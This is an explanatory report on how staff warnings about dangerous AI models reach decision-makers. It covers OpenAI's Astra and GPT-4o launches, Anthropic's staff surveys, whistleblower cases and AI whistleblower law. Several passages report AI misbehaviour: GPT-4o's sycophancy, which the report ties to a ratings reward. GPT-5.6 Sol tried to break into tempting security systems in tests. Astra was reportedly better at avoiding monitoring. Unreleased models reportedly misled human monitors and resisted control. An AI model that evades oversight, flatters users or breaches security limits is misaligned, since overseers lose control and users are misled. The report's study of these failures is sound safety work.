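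The checklist is most useful for judging the rejection of a warning. If officials would have ignored a warning whether or not it was true, because no such disaster had happened before or nobody was clearly in charge, their rejection is not evidence against it. This applies to many AI warnings, because they concern unprecedented events and technical details that few officials can follow.

It is less reliable for picking out the warners who are right. Clarke and Eddy started from warnings that had come true, so their cases give some idea of how common these traits are when the danger is real, but can't show how many anxious, data-driven experts were just as insistent and wrong. The banking analyst Meredith Whitney, one of their Cassandras, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. But in December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local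 governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the wave of defaults never came.

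## What do developers do when their own staff raise the alarm?

Employees who think a model is dangerous usually tell colleagues or managers before anyone outside the company hears. Their employer must then weigh that judgement against its test results, which often conflict with it. Google and OpenAI each launched a product despite doubts from people who had tried it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed a model after expert opinion matched the test results. By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to train new models at all.

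| | What staff or experts said | Evidence behind it | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | It gave false and dangerous answers | Examples from trying it | Senior executives | Launch as an "experiment" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | It "felt" slightly off | Impressions from trying it | OpenAI | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | It might have critical hacking ability | Early test results | OpenAI, under its safety framework | Pauses, more tests, restricted release |
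| Unreleased models, 2026 | They were too dangerous to release | Anonymous accounts of internal tests | Still in dispute | Company statements and calls for oversight |

### Launching over objections

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg later reported comments from employees who had tried Bard before the launch. One said that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. According to The New York Times, two employees who reviewed AI products recommended against the launch, and Jen Gennai, who led the review team, removed that recommendation from their document. Gennai told the newspaper that reviewers had no say in whether an experiment went ahead, and that the edited document listed more risks. Senior executives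 then approved a limited launch with disclaimers.

The reviewers had examples that anyone could check, and Google warned in its disclaimers that Bard could be wrong. But bad flying advice is dangerous only if somebody relies on it, and the examples couldn't show how many people would. ChatGPT made the same kind of error, so comparing the two would have weakened the case for holding Bard back.

Two years later, OpenAI's testers had a much vaguer complaint about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It told users what pleased them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before the launch generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small group of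 users and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

Experienced OpenAI staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company called "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but nobody in these sessions named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these concerns alone, but decided to launch it.

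OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks. The good A/B result was also weak evidence that the updated model was sound. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy down. The A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on it.

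It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every version, managers could learn nothing from the remark. But a short delay does little harm. If a botched launch does ten times as much harm as a needless week of testing, a week's delay is worthwhile once the chance of a serious problem exceeds about 9%, provided testers would find the problem in that week.

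OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers before some launches. Managers must still decide how many uneasy testers are enough to block a launch.

### What "cannot rule out" means

A safety framework can specify in advance what a developer does when the evidence is unclear. After a "cannot rule out" finding, the developer adds the safeguards for a capability threshold because the evidence doesn't show that the model is below it. An expert who doubts that a model is safe can therefore affect the outcome without proving that it is dangerous.

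Developers often reach this position because their tests have become too easy. A rule-out test sets a task that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails is probably safe. In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and all dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass the test. Failing lowers the chance of danger to zero, while passing raises it to about 36%. If 90% of harmless models pass a few years later, passing raises the chance to only about 11%, and hardly any model fails. The developer then has to find a harder test or rely on somebody's judgement.

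Anthropic made the first prominent finding of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as confidently as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model and added filters for weapons-related requests. According to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian summary of reporting by Axios, this was the first time Anthropic had placed a model on the third of its four risk levels.

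In July 2025, OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other tools. It applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability, one level below Critical, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had started preparing in June, as its models approached the High threshold.

Both companies went ahead with their launches. Responding to the finding took some computing power, and the filters annoyed some users by blocking harmless questions. A company can accept these drawbacks even when the evidence is doubtful. OpenAI's Critical threshold is more burdensome because it restricts how the company develops a model as well as how it releases one.

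### Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI reached that threshold for the first time with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The company based this conclusion on several days of internal tests, "in addition to expert assessments". Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI did not identify the experts or explain what they had added to the test results, which weakens the case as evidence for the influence of staff opinion.

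OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It began monitoring Astra's actions and written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

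In a second announcement on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that its two-week training pause had applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company moved safety research first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

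The Astra finding caused only some of these measures. OpenAI had stopped some research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and it later described the two-week training pause as a response to that incident. Earlier in the week of the Astra finding, its staff had already told a security conference about the slowdown. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. The measures most clearly due to the finding are the pause on Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and the monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools.

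The new monitoring rules also changed how staff had to respond to alarms. In June, the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue. Under the new rules, if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

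By 1 September, the evidence of what Astra could do had become much stronger, mainly through its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The browser attack took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file, and the operating-system attack gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI now concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the further tests supported the original doubt.

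The company also had new evidence about its safeguards. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another experiment placed the models in a copy of the environment used before the Hugging Face break-in and gave them very hard or impossible tasks, with tempting security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

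These figures made a release easier to defend, but some risk remained. Astra still complied with about one in twelve forbidden requests in the jailbreak tests, so OpenAI needed further filters to catch those. Astra may have scored zero in the second experiment because it respected the limits, or because it recognised a trap. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

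OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether such restraint would survive commercial pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It had once promised to stop training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that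 the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

Customers, by contrast, push developers to loosen safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic loosened some safeguards in early September after users complained about refusals, as both companies prepared to go public. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Some of the blocked questions were presumably harmless, so the change may have been sensible, but customers notice a needless refusal far more readily than a prevented attack.

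### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also had trouble with easy tests when judging whether its models could take over AI research. But while OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra as a reason for stronger safeguards, Anthropic used staff opinion to conclude that its models did not pose the danger.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely"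 couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the other 11 in the same way, so nobody would have noticed if one of them had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

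Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected to counting that person as a "no". The survey's wording may also have influenced participants. Its introduction told employees that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

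Another problem METR raised with the survey could have made the model look more dangerous, rather than safer, than it was. METR's own experiments with programmers led it to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. In a trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Staff who overrate a model's usefulness would also overrate the danger that it could replace them.

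METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed its publication and removed nothing.

In the survey of 18 staff for Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had the previous time, but it did not hold those discussions. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that they were also consistent with the model being one. If Mowshowitz is right, the survey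 provides little evidence either way.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than without any AI. Their answers varied widely but averaged about four times as much. The company was concerned about a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as researchers' output. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what staff reported.

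The reassuring conclusion comes mainly from Anthropic's estimate of how much researchers' output matters, not from the survey. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, *e*. If a 40-fold gain in productivity only doubles the pace, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If *e* were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. The survey data are consistent with either case.

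In the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than the employees had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. This is a rare case of a company checking informal judgements against the details. But Anthropic investigated only claims of success, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

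Anthropic has since added a test that depends less on opinion. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. That figure is itself a judgement, but outsiders can see how far each new model is from it.

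### Model 2

Anthropic revealed Model 2 in a risk report on 14 August 2026, describing it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). To anyone who remembered Mythos Preview, however, Model 2 looked like another model too dangerous for the public.

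OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, soon blurred this distinction. It attributed the decision to increased concern about cybersecurity and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The same risk report did raise Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of recent security incidents. The entry mistook this increase for a reason behind the decision. Anyone who counts withheld models as evidence of growing danger could easily include Model 2 by mistake.

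Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete. Zvi suggested that the model might be specialised for internal work, or that the company might also worry about causing harm or helping competitors. No published evidence favours these explanations over Anthropic's own. Despite the decision, employees relied heavily on the model for programming and generating data. Before wide internal use, Anthropic held a short review and first tried the model in areas with stronger controls. It admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

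### The November report

Mills's Axios report made the dispute over unreleased models public on 24 November. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. During some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or even impossible to control.

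Some staff thought researchers could still solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. One idea was to offer the strongest systems only through specialised products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that "multiple" employees feared executives would put profit before safety and thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

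OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company disputed in its reply that staff held these views. Anthropic's example is more useful than a general assurance because the company gave up time, but outsiders can't judge how much that mattered without knowing how long the delay lasted.

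Some of the claims fit what executives had already said publicly. In August, Sam Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". His statement makes it more believable that staff had seen worrying behaviour, but the much stronger claim that the behaviour was beyond control still rests on the anonymous accounts.

Anonymity lets employees speak without risking their jobs, and a reporter can check who they are and compare their stories. But the number of sources is weak evidence of how common the worry is. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the article, makes clear that some of the sources were outside the two companies. If the companies had 4,000 technical staff between them and only 2% were alarmed (both figures are invented), that would be 80 people, more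 than enough for two dozen interviews. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and several people may have described the same test or repeated what they heard in the same meeting.

Individual lawmakers quickly called for action, though their statements were not decisions by Congress. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, urged his party to prioritize oversight of AI companies and said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Sworn testimony could supply details the article lacked, such as which model misbehaved and in which test. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also a Democrat, said it was "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

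On the day the article came out, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in premarket trading. The coverage did not establish whether the article caused the fall.

The companies could find out how widespread the concern is by surveying everyone with access to the models. They could follow METR's recommendations for Anthropic's earlier surveys, which were to use neutral wording, survey more people, record how long each person had used the model, and let respondents give any probability. Answers would have to be anonymous, since employees may hesitate to tell their employer that its next product is unsafe. If 5% of staff with access thought a model was too dangerous to release, managers would want to know what that minority had seen, and if 60% thought so, a launch would be much harder to justify.

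## What carries a warning to someone who can act, and what blocks it?

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can rarely stop it alone. The concern normally has to go to a manager, then whoever leads safety work, then senior executives or the board. If the company doesn't respond, the employee can go to a regulator or the press.

Many concerns go unvoiced. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off told their employer, but someone else with an equally vague unease might decide it wasn't worth mentioning. If several people notice a problem and none speaks up, each may take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

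A manager who passes a concern on usually shortens it, and may leave out the example that made it convincing. Sometimes the manager removes the conclusion, as the head of Google's review team did with the recommendation against launching Bard. A safety lead may agree with a concern and still lack the authority to delay a launch.

Boards have that authority, but they meet only occasionally and get most of their information from executives. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report employees' safety disclosures to the board every quarter, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing its first doubts about the model, so a quarterly summary could easily reach a board after the launch.

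Regulators may lack the power to act on what they hear, and journalists can publish a concern but can't order a pause. Some people and companies skip most of these steps. Coxon went straight to the public after resigning, and Amazon took its worries about Fable 5 directly to US officials.

Passing a concern through several people also helps filter out mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning has to get past four people, each of whom passes on 80% of true warnings and 50% of false ones. About 41% of the true warnings and 6% of the false ones reach the board. The board should take a warning that arrives seriously, because a true warning is about 6.6 times as likely to reach it as a false one, but it never hears most of the true warnings. Adding a second, independent route with the same losses would raise these shares to about 65% of true warnings and 12% of false ones.

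### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known example of a warning that stopped partway came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, they argued by telephone against launching Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew. Thiokol's head of engineering at first supported them and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

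NASA managers responsible for the boosters objected strongly. The O-rings had also suffered damage on a launch at 75°F, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was to blame. Thiokol asked for a break in the call, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four Thiokol managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' objections.

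The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. Their charts focused on flights with damaged O-rings, but the commission later compared all the flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven launches with damage would include all four cold ones. With a chart of every flight, the engineers would have answered NASA's main objection, though they might not have changed the decision.

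The managers also required the engineers on this call to show that the boosters would fail, whereas launch reviewers would normally ask whether the boosters were safe. By contrast, a "cannot rule out" finding in AI lets doubt alone trigger stronger safeguards.

Challenger is a favourable example for people who give warnings. The engineers were worried about how one part would perform at a stated temperature in a launch the next morning, and few warnings about AI are that specific. People also remember the engineers' objection because the shuttle was lost, and would probably have forgotten it after a safe flight.

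### Thirty whistleblowers

Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager at the launch site, had refused to sign the approval. After he told the commission about the engineers' objections, Thiokol demoted him. It gave him a senior role again only after members of Congress protested. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how often whistleblowers are treated this way. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, and the most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations.

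For each case, Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields. Where evidence was missing, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means 17 of the 30 cases certainly fitted and three more might have.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, though rewards were rarely available. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each affected at least 40%. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it.

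Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unfairly dismissed 20–30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but helped those of 17–30%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would handle reports about AI. It should pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does, and perhaps more than the SEC's 10–30% because AI jobs pay so well. Employers should be banned from retaliating, and people who receive violent threats should get witness protection. The office should accept anonymous tips and protect its records against hackers. It should also advertise itself, advise people who are unsure whether they have a case, and employ enough staff. The SEC received about 25,000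 tips in 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say it has 30 to 50 employees sorting tips, which would mean at least 500 tips a year for each employee.

The sample includes only people whose reports were heard, so it can't show how often reporting works. Famous cases are also unlikely to be typical, particularly on anonymity, because a named person makes a better news story. Even if the cases were typical, retaliation in 17 of 30 is compatible, allowing for chance, with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The evidence therefore supports the finding that retaliation is common much better than it supports any exact percentage.

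The study is also about people who exposed wrongdoing, but someone who thinks a new model is extremely dangerous may have no wrongdoing to report. A reward based on fines would give that person nothing, because a company isn't fined if it hasn't broken the law. Protection, advice and a competent person to read the report would still help.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff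 from the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken such equity back, but the threat alone can keep people quiet.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators. Securities law gave the whistleblowers a way to complain about the agreements, but not about the danger of a model.

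Companies can also discourage warnings without a written agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either, and employees who can't tell why a coworker was dismissed may decide to stay silent.

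### The Right to Warn letter and the Gladstone report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

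The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding earned equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let current and former staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

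OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, which meets part of the second request only if it also reaches someone outside the company. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and the information released could help attackers or competitors. The second request reduces that problem because fewer people would need to publish if an independent body could receive the details and press the company to act.

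A few months earlier, outside researchers had tried to take staff concerns to the government. The US State Department had paid Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies, and published its report in March 2024. According to TIME, one employee privately described a "lax approach to safety" at their laboratory, and another feared that theirs couldn't contain a highly capable system. CNN reported that laboratory experts put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

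An intermediary can protect sources from retaliation and combine what people at competing companies know. But officials who read the Gladstone report couldn't tell which laboratory was lax, or question the person who thought so. The report proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train models, which is a very large step to base even partly on private remarks. Congress did not adopt them. The State Department had asked for the study in 2022, so the employees' concerns didn't prompt it, though they may have influenced what the government heard.

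### What the law protects

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may be protected from retaliation under two groups of laws. One protects only reports that a company has broken the law, while the other also protects reports of danger. All the laws below require the employee's belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

| Law or proposal | Who can use it | Covers danger when nobody has broken the law? | Status in December 2026 |
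|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | In force since January |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public can report incidents, but employees get no special protection | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and many contractors | Yes | In force |
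| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Not by itself | Protection in force since August |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly | Before Congress |

SB 53 followed advice from experts convened by California's governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and legal safeguards for outside evaluators. The law adopted whistleblower protections but gave evaluators no protection from retaliation. Early drafts had also protected contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, but the final version left them out.

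The statute, as published by FindLaw, bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The statute does not cover reports to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected a resignation post like Coxon's.

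It's unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading could include only part of the safety team. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could make the protections much stronger by how it interprets them. An employee outside the covered group can still report a breach of the law. Because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an engineer who thinks a model is far more dangerous than the company has told the public may be able to report the company's statement instead of the danger itself.

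The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is. Anthropic's main fear about Mythos Preview was that human attackers would use it, so an employee who shared that fear might have had no protection for reporting it.

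SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that the danger exists, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified through a leak, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The employee can also sue for damages and recover legal fees if they win, which is probably a bigger deterrent.

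New York's original RAISE Act of December 2025 protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns. The legislature removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The responsible office must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's. Most of the incidents listed in the act involve harm that has already happened, so the channel is of little use to someone who fears a future disaster.

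New York employees still have the state's general whistleblower law. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It does not require 50 casualties or a violation of the law. This older law protects employees who report a judgement of danger better than either AI statute does, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California.

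The European Commission opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports to its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. EU law protects people who report breaches, so reporting a danger is not enough to be protected. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reasonably believes that a company is ignoring such a risk may be able to report it as a breach.

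Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Other federal proposals could weaken state protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules. Employees in California might then depend on whatever protection Congress included.

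There is little evidence yet about how people use these laws. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information on employees' reports each year from January 2027, and New York's first report on safety incidents is due in 2028. Officials may also be unable to do much about the reports they receive. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that the state emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

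### A procedure for dissent

Protection from retaliation doesn't oblige anyone to answer a warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure that requires a response. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three people reviews it, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and can appeal the result.

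*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar procedure for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. Some agencies' dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, while the nuclear procedure is also meant to settle it. A company could use such a panel for disputes like the one over Anthropic's staff surveys. Both sides could present evidence to people who had not built the model, and the panel could ask for another test. A written decision would make it harder for a manager to tone down the objection.

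However, the nuclear commission is a regulator and does not sell reactors, whereas an AI company's panel would consist of people whose shares might lose value if they delayed a launch. Employees may also be afraid to take concerns to the panel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that dissenters have occasionally faced retaliation at government agencies that formally forbid it, and that nobody has tested whether federal whistleblower law covers these channels.

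A panel also takes time, which matters if a model is already misbehaving. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately. They would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. This limits the disruption from a false alarm while giving the person closest to the evidence some authority. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms works similarly, but it is triggered by a monitoring system rather than by a worried employee.

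### Assessors inside the company

Another approach is to give independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left some agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

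The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in and showed that the terms of access can limit what evaluators learn and publish. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, and OpenAI could remove most non-public information from their report. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, and Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

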